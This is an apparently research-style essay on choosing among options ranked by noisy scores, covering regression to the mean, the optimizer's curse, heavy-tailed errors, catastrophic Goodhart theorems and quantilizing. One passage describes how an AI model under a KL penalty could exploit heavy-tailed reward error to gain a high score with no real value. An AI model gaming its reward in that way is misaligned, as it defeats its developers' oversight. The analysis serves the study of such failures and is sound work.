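Every true value behind scores just below zero is better than every true value behind scores just above it, so the lower range dominates the higher one as completely as possible. The best rule's 1/8 comes from the two good ranges together, but any threshold low enough to accept both also accepts the bad range between them, which cancels half the gain.

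Trimming helps here only if the cut is in the right place. A random pick from the top three ranges has an expected value of 1/12. Removing the top two leaves scores from −0.5 to 0 and raises the expected value to 1/4. Removing only the highest range leaves one good range and one bad one, so the expected value falls to zero.

Milgrom describes a similar reversal in pay. Profit is the agent's effort, which is between 0 and 0.9, plus luck, which is either 0 or 1. A profit of 1.0 can come only from zero effort and good luck, while a profit of 0.1 means the agent's effort was 0.1. The best contract can therefore pay less for the larger profit.

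The damage in the uniform example comes from the shape of the errors rather than their maximum size. If errors were spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, instead of always being at one end or the other, m(u) would be u/2, and a threshold at zero would be optimal and give 1/12. In *A Comparison of Noisy Signals in Screening*, Lagziel and Lehrer prove more generally that errors spread evenly over an interval make thresholds optimal for any distribution of true values and any share to be accepted. When errors are always exactly 0.5 in size, the best rule gives more than 1/12, but the best threshold gives less.

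Smaller errors of the same kind do less harm. Lagziel and Lehrer also consider errors of exactly one-third, upwards or downwards, and say the best rule accepts scores from 0 to 1/6 and from 1/3 to 5/6. The foundation should also accept scores from −1/3 to −1/6, which they omit, because those scores can come only from true values between 0 and 1/6. With this addition, the best rule gives 1/12 per candidate. A threshold at zero gives 5/72, or five-sixths as much, even though dominance still fails.

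## Regression to the mean and the value lost by trimming

One common reason to distrust the highest scores is that they tend to fall when checked. If scores contain random errors, actions rank at the top partly because they are good and partly because their errors happened to be positive. Their true values are therefore usually closer to the average than their scores are. This is called regression to the mean. Geneticists encounter it when they search the genome for variants associated with a trait. *SumVg*, a paper on estimating heritability, explains that the most extreme test statistics may be extreme simply by chance, so the true effects of those variants tend to be smaller than the observed ones.

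Regression to the mean is not itself a reason to trim, because under the error models that statisticians use most, the conditional mean curve m keeps rising through the highest scores, so trimming lowers expected value.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

In decisions, this effect is called the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* and found that the expected disappointment grows with the number of options. For three options of equal worth, it is 0.85 standard deviations. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures of 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The same calculation gives about 2.04 for thirty.

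The curse does not depend on normal errors or on options of equal worth. Ben-Haim's proof needs only unbiased estimates. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

estimate(i) − value(i) ≥ estimate(i) − value(j) ≥ estimate(j) − value(j).

The first step holds because j is worth at least as much as i, and the second because i has the highest estimate. Since the estimate of j is unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left-hand side averages zero or more.

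Smith and Winkler also consider three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, each with an estimate whose standard deviation is 1. Someone who picks the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. (The 2006 paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after learning of an error in their simulation.) The three ranks compare as follows:

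| Rank by estimate | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Highest | 0.68 |
| Middle | 0 |
| Lowest | −0.68 |

The highest estimate averages about 1.22, far more than the 0.68 the chooser receives, but either of the other two picks would have been worse. Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse*. The curse is an over-optimistic forecast of what the chosen option will bring, and the choice itself may still be good.

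Errors that all the estimates share do not contribute to the curse. Suppose two options have the same true value and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. With independent errors, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate overstates the value by half a unit on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, for example because they rely on the same forecast of oil reserves, the average overstatement is zero.

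### The normal case

Suppose the foundation's plans have normally distributed true values with mean μ and variance τ², and each score adds an independent normal error with mean zero and variance σ². Define

k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The covariance of V − kU with U is τ² − k(τ² + σ²), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so V − kU has the same mean at every score, (1 − k)μ. Adding ku back gives the expected true value at score u:

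m(u) = μ + k(u − μ).

Expected true value rises in a straight line with the score, with a slope k between 0 and 1. If true values average 50, and the standard deviations of true values and scoring errors are both 10, then k is one half. A plan that scores 70 has an expected value of 60, and a plan that scores 90 has an expected value of 70. The score of 90 is too high by 20 points on average, compared with 10 points for the score of 70, but the higher-scoring plan still has an expected value 10 points greater.

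Larger errors make the line flatter, but it still slopes upwards. With an error standard deviation of 30, k falls to 0.1, and the same two plans have expected values of 52 and 54. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (Vaeth, 2025) shows that this flattening also occurs beyond the normal distribution. If the true values have a symmetric, log-concave distribution and the errors have a symmetric, log-concave density, scaling up the errors moves the expected true value at every score towards the overall mean or leaves it unchanged.

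### Normal errors with any distribution of true values

True values need not be normal for m to keep rising. They may be skewed, fall into separate clusters or include a few disasters. As long as the errors are normal, independent of true value and of the same variance σ² for every action, the slope of the curve is

m′(u) = Var(V | U = u) / σ²,

where Var(V | U = u) is the variance of true value among actions with score u. A variance is never negative, so m never falls. Dytso, Poor and Shamai (2021), in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise*, credit the formula to Hatsell and Nolte.

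The derivation takes a few lines, which follow an appendix to *Estimation with Random Linear Mixing, Belief Propagation and Compressed Sensing* (2010). Let g be the density of true values and φ the density of the error, and define

A_r(u) = ∫ v^r g(v) φ(u − v) dv.

Then A₀ is the density of scores at u, the conditional mean is m = A₁/A₀, and the conditional mean of V² is A₂/A₀. Differentiating the normal density with respect to u multiplies it by (v − u)/σ², so

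A_r′ = (A_{r+1} − uA_r) / σ².

The quotient rule now gives

m′ = (A₁′A₀ − A₁A₀′) / A₀² = (A₂A₀ − A₁²) / (σ²A₀²) = [A₂/A₀ − (A₁/A₀)²] / σ².

The two terms that contain u cancel. The expression left in square brackets is the mean of V² minus the square of the mean of V, which is the conditional variance.

This rules out the earlier case in which one of the foundation's top ten plans was a disaster worth −340. Such a plan would need an error of 440 points to score 100. If errors are normal and independent of true value, a terrible plan is no more likely than a good one to get an error that large, and it almost always scores near the bottom. A disaster among the top scores is therefore evidence that the model of the errors is wrong.

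The formula also shows when trimming loses little value. In an example that Dytso and colleagues use, true values are equally likely to be 1 or −1. With an error variance of 1, the conditional mean is the hyperbolic tangent of the score u, which is 0.76 at a score of 1, 0.96 at 2 and 0.995 at 3. The curve is steep around zero, where the true value is most uncertain, and almost flat at high scores, where the true value is almost certainly 1. Picking at random between the 90th and 99th percentiles, instead of from the whole top 10%, therefore lowers the expected value by only about 0.002.

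Such errors also have the monotone likelihood ratio property, so the guarantee covers every increasing utility function. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) proves this directly for normal errors. For an increasing function F, the slope of the expected value of F(V) is the conditional covariance of V and F(V) divided by σ². This covariance cannot be negative because F(V) increases with V.

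### Log-concave errors

Andrews, Arnold and Krutchkoff (1972) had proved in a lemma that m rises under normal errors for every distribution of true values. Others have proved it again, and *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (2023) does so for picking the best of several noisy options. Ma (1999), in *On the posterior distribution of a location parameter*, extended the result to "strongly unimodal" errors, which means log-concave, a stronger condition than having a single peak. Chambers and Healy's reversals, in which a lower score dominates a higher one, can occur even with symmetric, single-peaked errors.

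*Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) has a short proof. It rests on the fact that log-concave errors have the monotone likelihood ratio property. Take two scores, with u₂ higher than u₁, and let f be the density of the error. The property then requires that the following ratio never fall as v rises:

f(u₂ − v) / f(u₁ − v).

If f is log-concave, the slope of log f never increases. As v rises, the slope of the logarithm of f(u₂ − v)/f(u₁ − v) is the slope of log f at u₁ − v minus its slope at the larger number u₂ − v. This difference is never negative, so the ratio never falls as v rises. The distribution of true value given the higher score u₂ therefore stochastically dominates the distribution given u₁, and its mean is at least as high.

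A theorem that Efron proved in 1965 explains why people so easily mistake overstatement for low value. *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (Saumard and Wellner, 2017) describes the result. If two independent variables have log-concave densities, then the expected value of any function that is non-decreasing in both variables, conditional on their sum, is non-decreasing in the sum. A score is the sum of true value and error, so if these are independent and have log-concave densities, a higher score means a higher expected true value and also a higher expected error. An auditor who looked only at the errors would see them grow with the score and might conclude that the top-scoring actions were the wrong ones to choose, even though they have the highest expected true value.

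High scores can also understate true value. In *Updating Toward the Signal*, Chambers and Healy consider true values clustered tightly around −10 and 10, with errors spread evenly between −2 and 2. An action that scores 9 is then worth about 10, which is further from the overall mean of zero than its score. They prove that the expected true value always lies between the overall mean and the score if true values and errors are independent and both have symmetric, single-peaked densities. This property neither implies nor follows from a rising m, so evidence of regression to the mean does not show whether m rises or falls.

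Normal, logistic and uniform error distributions are all log-concave. The double-exponential distribution, whose density falls by the same proportion with each extra unit of error, is a borderline case. If errors have this distribution and no plan can be worth more than 100, all scores above 100 carry the same information, because the factor by which a score favours one true value over another is the same for each of them. So m is flat above 100, and trimming within that range changes nothing. With still heavier tails, m can decrease as the score rises, and Vaeth cites a 1973 paper by Dawid in which extreme observations eventually have no influence.

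### What trimming costs

The normal case shows how much expected value trimming loses when it is a mistake. Suppose true values have mean zero and standard deviation 1. The average true value of the top fraction q of actions by score is the correlation between score and true value multiplied by φ(z)/q, where z is the standardised score at which the top fraction begins and φ is now the standard normal density. The table compares a random pick from the top 10% with one from between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

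| Standard deviation of error | Excluded top 1% | Top 10% | Trimmed band | Loss from trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

Trimming loses about 5.8% of the expected value in every row. Noise lowers the value of all three groups in the same proportion, so it shrinks the absolute loss from trimming but never turns it into a gain. In the middle row, the average score overstates true value by 1.24 for the top 10% and by 1.17 for the band. Trimming therefore reduces disappointment by 0.07, which equals the value it loses.

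The loss from trimming depends more on how many top actions are excluded than on how noisy the scores are. With an error standard deviation of 1, excluding the top 0.1% lowers expected value by about 0.01, while excluding the upper half of the top 10% lowers it by 0.22. The loss depends even more on what the chooser would otherwise have done. Taking the highest-scoring of 1,000 actions has an expected value of 2.29, so a chooser who switches from that to the band loses 1.12. Taking the action at the 99th percentile has an expected value of about 1.64, which is higher than that of a random pick from the untrimmed top 10%.

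Whether trimming is worth a loss of 0.07 depends on how far the model could be wrong about the top 1%. The excluded actions are worth 0.72 more on average than the band, so trimming breaks even only if something the model leaves out lowers their average by that much. If one in a hundred of them were a disaster, the disaster would have to be about 72 standard deviations worse than the model predicts. If one in ten were, about 7 would be enough. Neither is impossible, but regression to the mean gives the chooser no reason to expect either, so the chooser needs some other reason to trim.

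### When a few actions hold most of the value

The premium is much higher if a small number of actions are worth far more than the rest. A Pareto distribution describes this situation. The share of actions worth more than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), so with an exponent α of 2, doubling the level leaves a quarter as many actions above it. For any α above 1, the average of the top fraction q is q^(−1/α) times the overall average. If the score is accurate, the same trim has these effects, in multiples of the overall average:

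| Exponent α | Excluded top 1% | Top 10% | Trimmed band | Loss from trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.64 | 2.15 | 1.88 | 13% |
| 2 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 2.40 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 21.54 | 4.64 | 2.76 | 40% |

With an exponent of 2, the top 1% of actions account for a tenth of all the value, so a chooser who trims them loses that tenth.

Moderate noise does not change this much. Dytso and colleagues discuss an identity, usually credited to Maurice Tweedie, which holds for independent normal errors and any distribution of true values:

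m(u) = u + σ² × (slope of the logarithm of the density of scores at u).

When true values and errors are both normal, the log density of scores falls ever more steeply as scores rise, so the overstatement keeps growing. If the true values instead follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, the slope of the log density at a high score u is roughly −3/u, so the overstatement shrinks. With a smallest true value of 1 and an error standard deviation of 1, a score of 10 is too high by about 0.3 on average, and a score of 30 by only 0.1. Very high scores in the Pareto case are therefore the most accurate in the upper part of the ranking, because they are much more likely to come from an exceptional action than from an exceptional error.

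These figures depend on light-tailed errors. Even if a few plans are vastly better than the rest, the possibility of a few very large scoring errors can reverse the conclusion.

### Tasks that need an exceptional result

Averages understate the loss from trimming for a chooser who needs an unusually good plan. In the normal example with an error standard deviation of 1, if the chooser needs a plan worth at least 3, about one plan in 740 is good enough.

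| Random pick from | Chance of a true value of at least 3 |
|---|---|
| Excluded top 1% | 6.7% |
| Top 10% | 1.2% |
| Trimmed band | 0.6% |

Trimming lowers the expected value by less than 6% but roughly halves the chance of success. With an accurate score the effect is even larger, because every plan worth at least 3 is in the top 1% and the band contains none of them.

Both quantilizing and trimming can be impractical for hard tasks. A quantilizer whose base distribution describes what people ordinarily do suits a routine task such as stacking blocks, for which a 99th-percentile performance is more than enough. But curing cancer would require actions that people almost never take, and a rule that keeps a system's actions ordinary would prevent them. The designer could draw candidates from a better source, such as plans by leading researchers, so that even an ordinary candidate is good,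 but this helps only to the extent that the source already contains plans that would work.

Another possible way round the objection is to choose each step of a plan separately and keep every step within ordinary limits. Suppose a plan's total score is the sum of a hundred independent, normally distributed step scores. A plan at the 99th percentile has steps that average only 0.23 standard deviations above the mean, about the 59th percentile for a single step. If every step is at the 99th percentile instead, the total is more than 23 standard deviations above the mean. Drawing whole plans from the base distribution would produce a total that high about once in 10^119 attempts.

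Step-by-step selection can therefore produce exceptional plans, but it removes the protection expected from ordinary actions. Drawing one action from the band between the 90th and 99th percentiles makes it at most 11.1 times as likely as it was before selection. Over a hundred such draws, the limit for a whole sequence is 11.1^100, or more than 10^104, which is too large to limit hidden harm in practice. Moderation at each step might still help, for instance if disasters come from single extreme actions rather than from unusual combinations. If the combinations are the danger, the chooser has to rank and trim whole plans, which also excludes the exceptional ones.

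## Errors with heavy tails or unequal reliability

With log-concave errors, the expected true value m(u) never falls as the score u rises. If a few scores are much less reliable than the rest, or if very large errors are not especially rare, m can rise and then fall, even though the errors are still independent of true value. This happens because a very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good action.

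### A few unreliable scores

Suppose the true values of the foundation's plans are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst understood 95% of the plans well, and the errors in their scores are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The analyst misunderstood the other 5%, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 5. The foundation doesn't know which plans are which.

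The formula for normal errors gives an expected true value of u/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.8u, for a reliable score of u, and u/(1 + 5²), or about 0.04u, for an unreliable one. The curve m is the average of these two values, weighted by the probability that a plan's score of u is reliable or unreliable. The last column of the table shows what m would be if every error came from a single normal distribution with the same overall standard deviation, 1.22.

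| Score | Chance that the score is unreliable | m | m with one normal error distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 26% | 1.80 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.65 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.22 | 2.01 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.38 | 4.02 |

A reliable score of 5 would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean for reliable scores, while an unreliable score of 5 is less than one standard deviation above the mean for unreliable scores. So although only a twentieth of all scores are unreliable, nearly all scores around 5 are. The curve peaks at about 1.84, near a score of 2.8, and then falls until a score of about 5.2. After that it rises slowly, because even an unreliable score carries a little information.

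About 5.2% of plans score above 2, and their true values average 1.38. The 1.3% of plans that score above 3.5 average only 0.43, because 94% of those scores are unreliable. Leaving them out raises the expected value of a random pick among plans scoring above 2 from 1.38 to 1.69. Plans between the 90th and 99th percentiles, the band in the LessWrong question, average 1.48, compared with 1.36 for the whole top 10%.

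The other suggestion on LessWrong, to take the action at the 99th percentile, would work poorly here. That plan scores about 4.3 but has an expected value of 0.39, less than the roughly 0.44 from always funding the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans. The plan at the 98th percentile has an expected value of 1.84.

Trimming still isn't right for everyone. A foundation that needs a plan worth at least 4 has a 0.3% chance of getting one if it picks a plan that scores 5, but only about a 0.01% chance if it picks one that scores 3, because a score of 5 is rarely reliable, but when it is, the plan is exceptional. So neither score has first-order stochastic dominance over the other, even though plans that score 3 have a much higher mean value.

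Trimming is also a crude substitute for knowing which scores are unreliable. If the foundation knew which scores were reliable and drew only from those above 2, it could expect a value of 1.96. It would then have no reason to exclude the highest reliable scores, because m rises with the score within each group. Vaeth's result extends the advice to discount unreliable scores beyond the normal case.

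### When one huge error is the likelier explanation

The same reversal can occur when all the errors come from one distribution, if its tail is heavy enough. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains this by finding the most likely combination of value and error behind a high score. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of outcomes at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. Because more extreme outcomes are so much rarer, high scores tend to combine a fairly high value with a fairly large error. If value and error are both standard normal, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 as from a value of 0 and an error of 10.

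Suppose the error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation. Extreme errors then become only about eight times rarer when their size doubles. A score of 10 is about 18,000 times as likely to come from an average plan with an error of 10 as from a plan with a value of 5 and an error of 5.

The Laplace (double exponential) distribution is the borderline case, as it was when true values had an upper limit. If true values are standard normal and an error e has density proportional to exp(−|e|/s), m levels off at 1/s. In the table, true values are standard normal and all three kinds of error have a standard deviation of 1.

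| Score | m, normal error | m, Laplace error | m, Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | 0.42 |

The three columns are close up to a score of 3, and in each case fewer than 2% of plans score higher than that. Among those plans, trimming lowers expected value with normal errors, makes almost no difference with Laplace errors and raises expected value with Student errors.

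Statisticians have long known about the third case. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces it to de Finetti in 1961 and to Lindley, who in 1968 suggested using heavy-tailed distributions to make conclusions less sensitive to outliers. Dawid's 1973 result, mentioned earlier, came from following up Lindley's suggestion. These statisticians saw the falling curve as an advantage, because someone who calculates with the right error distribution automatically disregards an absurd observation. The curve is a problem only for someone who ranks actions by raw score. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi) reviews the formal proofs and notes that they do not yet cover models as complex as those in routine use.

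Unequal reliability can create a heavy tail even when every error is normal. Suppose the standard deviation of the error varies from plan to plan and follows an exponential distribution. The chance of an error larger than x then falls more slowly than any exponential, roughly as exp(−cx^(2/3)) for some constant c. If true values are standard normal, m peaks at a fairly low score and then falls back towards the overall mean as the score rises.

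*Whether or Where?* (2026) tests several kinds of error by simulating a chooser who draws N options and takes the one with the highest score. True values are spread evenly over an interval. With normal errors, the expected true value of the choice never fell as N rose to 512, and with Laplace errors it levelled off. When errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, it eventually fell at all six levels of correlation tested. A t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is also technically heavy-tailed, but it produced no downturn up to 512 options, perhaps because its tail is too far out to matter in a pool of that size.

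### The theorem on the limit

In *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel to their first post, Thomas and Kwa proved that very strict selection can be no better than random choice. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, restate the theorem. The titles refer to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Let the score be V + X, where the error X is independent of the true value V. The theorem has three further conditions:

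- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that the chance that the sum of two independent errors exceeds x approaches twice the chance that a single error does, as x grows. In effect, a very large sum almost always comes from one very large error.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor. Formally, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero for some p greater than 1.

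The threshold average π(t) then tends to the overall mean of V as t rises. Power-law and log-normal errors are both subexponential. With either kind of error, normal or bounded true values have light enough tails to satisfy the third condition.

Thomas and Kwa prove this by examining how selection changes the distribution of V. Among actions that score at least t, the density of V at v is proportional to its original density there times P(X > t − v). They split the possible values of v into four regions, using a margin h(t) that grows slowly with t. The table follows their example, with t = 25 and h(t) = 4.

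| True value | Why the region does not move the average |
|---|---|
| Below −4 | Such values are rare, and the larger error they require makes them rarer still |
| −4 to 4 | P(X > 25 − v) is almost the same for every v here, so the distribution keeps its shape |
| 4 to 21 | Both value and error would have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than one huge error |
| Above 21 | Value has a lighter tail than error, so this is much less likely than a huge error |

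In the last region, true values above t contribute roughly t times their probability to the average. The ratio of that probability to the probability of a huge error therefore has to shrink faster than 1/t, so a slightly lighter tail is not enough.

Some trim must therefore help. If the score carries any useful information, π is above the overall mean at some threshold. Since π later returns to the mean, it must fall between that threshold and some higher one, and trimming raises expected value exactly when π falls. The theorem does not show where to cut, and the actions worth leaving out could be the top 1% or the top billionth.

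Independence also limits the damage, since selecting the top slice is never worse on average than picking at random from the whole pool. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* includes a short proof. For any fixed error x, passing the threshold means that V is at least t − x, and the average of V above a cutoff is never less than its overall average. Since this holds for every x, it also holds on average. If the foundation's top ten plans average 20, as in the earlier example, independent errors could be the cause only if the whole pool averages 20 or less.

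Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero, as it does for normal errors, and true values have no upper limit, then π rises without limit. But trimming can still help at the scores a chooser will actually see. The mixture of reliable and unreliable scores meets both conditions, because even its wide errors are normal, yet its curve m returns to the peak of 1.84 only at a score of about 48, which roughly one plan in 10²² would reach.

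The same paper shows that another safeguard fails under heavy-tailed error. Developers who train an AI model to score well often penalise it for departing from its original behaviour, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose the model makes scores above t occur with probability c/t. This raises its expected score by about c, but the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The model can therefore get a very high expected score with almost no penalty and no gain in true value. A bounded score prevents this, and a rule that excludes the extreme scores would too.

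### Reversals when true values have an upper limit

Raising the threshold can lower expected value even when the errors are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. *A Bias of Screening* proves in its first theorem that for every bounded, non-constant distribution of true values, there is an independent, symmetric error with the following effect at two thresholds. The average true value above the lower threshold can be made as close as desired to the best possible value, while the average above the higher threshold equals the overall mean.

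Lagziel and Lehrer prove that leaving out the highest-scoring actions can raise expected value, using an error that is usually zero but occasionally very large. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score is exactly right 99.8% of the time, one unit too high 0.1% of the time and one unit too low 0.1% of the time. Nearly all the actions that score at least 0.99 are excellent, and the group's average true value is 0.95. But only inflated scores can reach 1 or more, and inflation is equally likely at any true value, so the actions with those scores average 0.5. Leaving them out raises the group's average to 0.995.

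The standard deviation of this error is only 0.045, and the correlation between score and true value is about 0.99. Greater accuracy makes the reversal sharper here because it leaves almost only excellent plans in the band just below the cut. Lagziel and Lehrer find the same kind of bias with a smoother error distribution, in which errors are nearly always small but occasionally larger in either direction.

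Raising the threshold can lower the average true value of the plans that pass by at most the full range of the errors, from the most negative to the most positive, so small bounded errors can do only a little harm. The bias also cannot arise when the threshold is so low that a plan with a below-average true value could pass even with the largest possible negative error.

Heinsalu gives a simple version of Chambers and Healy's reversal, in which a lower score dominates a higher one. True values lie between 0 and 1. The density of an error e is 1 − 2e/3 for e between 0 and 1, and 1/3 for e between 1 and 2. Whatever the true value is, a score of 2 requires an error between 1 and 2. Those errors are all equally likely, so the score carries no information about the true value. A score of 1 requires an error of 1 − v, which is more likely for plans with higher true values v. If true values are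 spread evenly, their average is 0.58 given a score of 1 and 0.5 given a score of 2. The same error reverses these two scores for every non-constant distribution of true values that extends over the interval.

These constructions use specially chosen errors and compare particular scores or thresholds, but Heinsalu's main extension covers a whole range of scores. Suppose true values cannot exceed b, and the log density of the errors falls less and less steeply beyond some size e*, which makes the tail heavier than an exponential one. For any two scores above b + e*, the lower score dominates the higher one. With the Student errors in the earlier table, e* is 1, so the order reverses for all scores above b + 1. Pareto errors satisfy the condition from their smallest value upwards. Exponential errors are again the borderline case.

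Heinsalu suggests tax evasion as a practical example, with the direction reversed. The score is declared wealth, which understates true wealth, so a very low declaration may come from someone who hides a lot. In data that Heinsalu cites, people in the lowest tenth by declared wealth had more total wealth than those in the second-lowest tenth. This fits the pattern, but richer people were also more likely to hide wealth, so the errors were not independent of true wealth.

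### Which tail is heavier

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine whether score and true value remain correlated among the top-scoring options for several pairs of true-value and error distributions. When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential, the expected true value stops rising once the score threshold passes 1. If the average error is 0.1, it then stays at 0.90 however strict the selection becomes. With power-law errors, the expected true value rises, then falls sharply back to the overall mean of 0.5.

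They explain the fall by a property of power laws. If the density of errors falls as x^(−β), errors above x exceed it by x/(β − 2) on average. When β is 3.5, a worthless plan needs an error of at least 2 to score 2 or more, and the worthless plans that do so have an average score of 3.33. A perfect plan needs an error of at least 1, and the perfect plans that reach the same threshold average 2.67. Among plans that score at least 2, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

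If true values also follow a power law, with density falling as v^(−γ), and have the heavier tail, the correlation among the top scores approaches 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that this correlation becomes negative whenever errors have the heavier tail, but the constant in their formula has the required sign only when γ exceeds β by more than 1. This agrees with the more-than-linear condition in Thomas and Kwa's theorem. When γ exceeds β by less than 1, most of the very highest scores come from errors, but the few that come from real value are worth so much that π keeps rising. Someone who inspected the top scorers would find that most had little real value and might conclude that trimming would help, when it would lower expected value.

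El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when true value and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value within the top fraction slowly approaches zero as selection becomes stricter, but expected true value keeps rising. The fading correlation is therefore not a reason to leave out the highest-scoring actions. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case and show that it can persist when value and error are jointly normal but correlated.

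In the 2024 paper and in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a "strong" Goodhart's law means that further selection lowers expected true value. But Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only when expected true value falls to its lowest possible level, and "weak" when it stays below its maximum. Their weak category therefore includes both exponential errors, where trimming among the highest scores changes nothing, and independent power-law errors, where it helps.

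El-Mhamdi and Hoang also report numerical results for log-normal errors in which expected true value rises, falls and rises again, but they warn that these results may be unreliable. True values are bounded in this example and log-normal errors are subexponential, so Thomas and Kwa's theorem implies that expected true value must eventually fall again after any second rise.

### Tails that are hard to observe

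Whether trimming helps depends on features of the error distribution that few choosers can measure. The next table shows results for the earlier mixture of reliable and unreliable scores, with only the share of unreliable scores changed. The last column is calculated from unrounded averages.

| Share of unreliable scores | Excluded top 1% | Top 10% | Trimmed band | Effect of trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
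| 0.1% | 2.33 | 1.57 | 1.48 | −0.08 |
| 1% | 1.82 | 1.53 | 1.50 | −0.03 |
| 2% | 1.27 | 1.49 | 1.51 | +0.02 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 1.36 | 1.48 | +0.12 |

The break-even share of unreliable scores is between 1% and 2%. A foundation that checked 100 past scores against the results might not be able to tell whether its own share is above or below that. Even if 2% of scores were unreliable, a sample of 100 would include none about 13% of the time. In this example, at least, a mistake in either direction lowers expected value by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

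The point at which selection becomes harmful can also vary widely, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is not much use for setting a cut. They suggest that with heavy-tailed errors, selecting a fraction smaller than the noise-to-signal ratio (the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the true values) may be counterproductive. By this rule, a score with a correlation of 0.99 with the true values would be unsafe for selecting less than about the top 14%. But in their example with power laws for both value and error, the ratio was 1 in 256, and selection became harmful only when the selected fraction was down to about one in four million.

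The distribution of the scores is easier to observe, and it would be enough if the foundation knew that true values were normal. Tweedie's identity, given earlier for normal errors, also works with the roles of value and error exchanged. If true values are normal with mean μ and variance τ², and errors have any distribution with a smooth density, then

m(u) = μ − τ² × (slope of the logarithm of the density of scores at u).

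The curve m therefore falls wherever the log density of scores is flattening out. With enough plans, the foundation could see this in a histogram of the scores without checking any true values.

But if the foundation does not know the shape of the true values, it can't settle the question from the histogram. Swapping the original distributions of errors and true values makes errors standard normal and gives true values the mixed distribution, so 5% of plans have unusually large effects, good or bad. Every score is as common as before, but the expected true value at a score of 5 is 4.78 instead of 0.22.

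| | Scores above 2 | After removing scores above 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme scores come mostly from errors | 1.38 | 1.69 |
| Extreme scores come mostly from true values | 2.06 | 0.76 |

Trimming gains 0.32 in the first case and loses 1.30 in the second. The foundation could not tell which case applies by collecting more scores, however many. It would have to check true values, particularly those of the highest-scoring plans, or rely on what it knows about how extreme values and errors arise. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Actual financial returns have heavy tails, so a designer who caps extreme rewards removes the agent's incentive to consider huge gains and losses.

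Background knowledge may not help much either. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, observe that from earlier information one can learn a lot about the centre and spread of a distribution but very little about its tails. Yet the tails are crucial when an observation conflicts with expectations, as a score far above all the others does.

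## Errors tied to true value or to the search for high scores

The top scorers are guaranteed to be no worse on average than a random draw only if errors are independent. If errors are not independent, the top scorers can be the worst actions in the pool. In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which studies independent errors, one of its authors judges dependent errors more important overall.

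Dependence alone does not justify trimming. If true value and error are jointly normal, with variances τ² and σ² and covariance c, then m is a straight line with slope

(τ² + c) / (τ² + σ² + 2c).

The slope is negative only if c is below −τ², and a chooser who knew that should reverse the whole ranking rather than trim the top. The line is also straight under any elliptical distribution (one whose contours of equal probability are ellipses) with a finite mean, however heavy its tails. Trimming can help while lower scores remain useful only if the relation between error and true value changes at high scores.

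### Normal errors and a broken guarantee

Another comment on the same post gives an example in which true values are standard normal. Actions with true values between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and every other action is scored exactly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. If every action had the normal error, m(u) would be u/5, which rises without limit. In the example, the threshold average tends to 1, although the commenter thought it tends to 0.

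To see why, note that an action worth more than 1 can reach a high score u only by being worth u, and the density of such actions shrinks like exp(−u²/2). Errors large enough to lift a mediocre action to u shrink only like exp(−u²/8), apart from smaller terms. Almost all very high scores therefore belong to actions worth between −1 and 1. Among these, the density of true value v is proportional to

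φ(v) exp(−(u − v)²/8), and so to φ(v) exp(−v²/8) exp(uv/4).

The last factor favours higher values of v more and more strongly as u rises, so the true values crowd towards 1.

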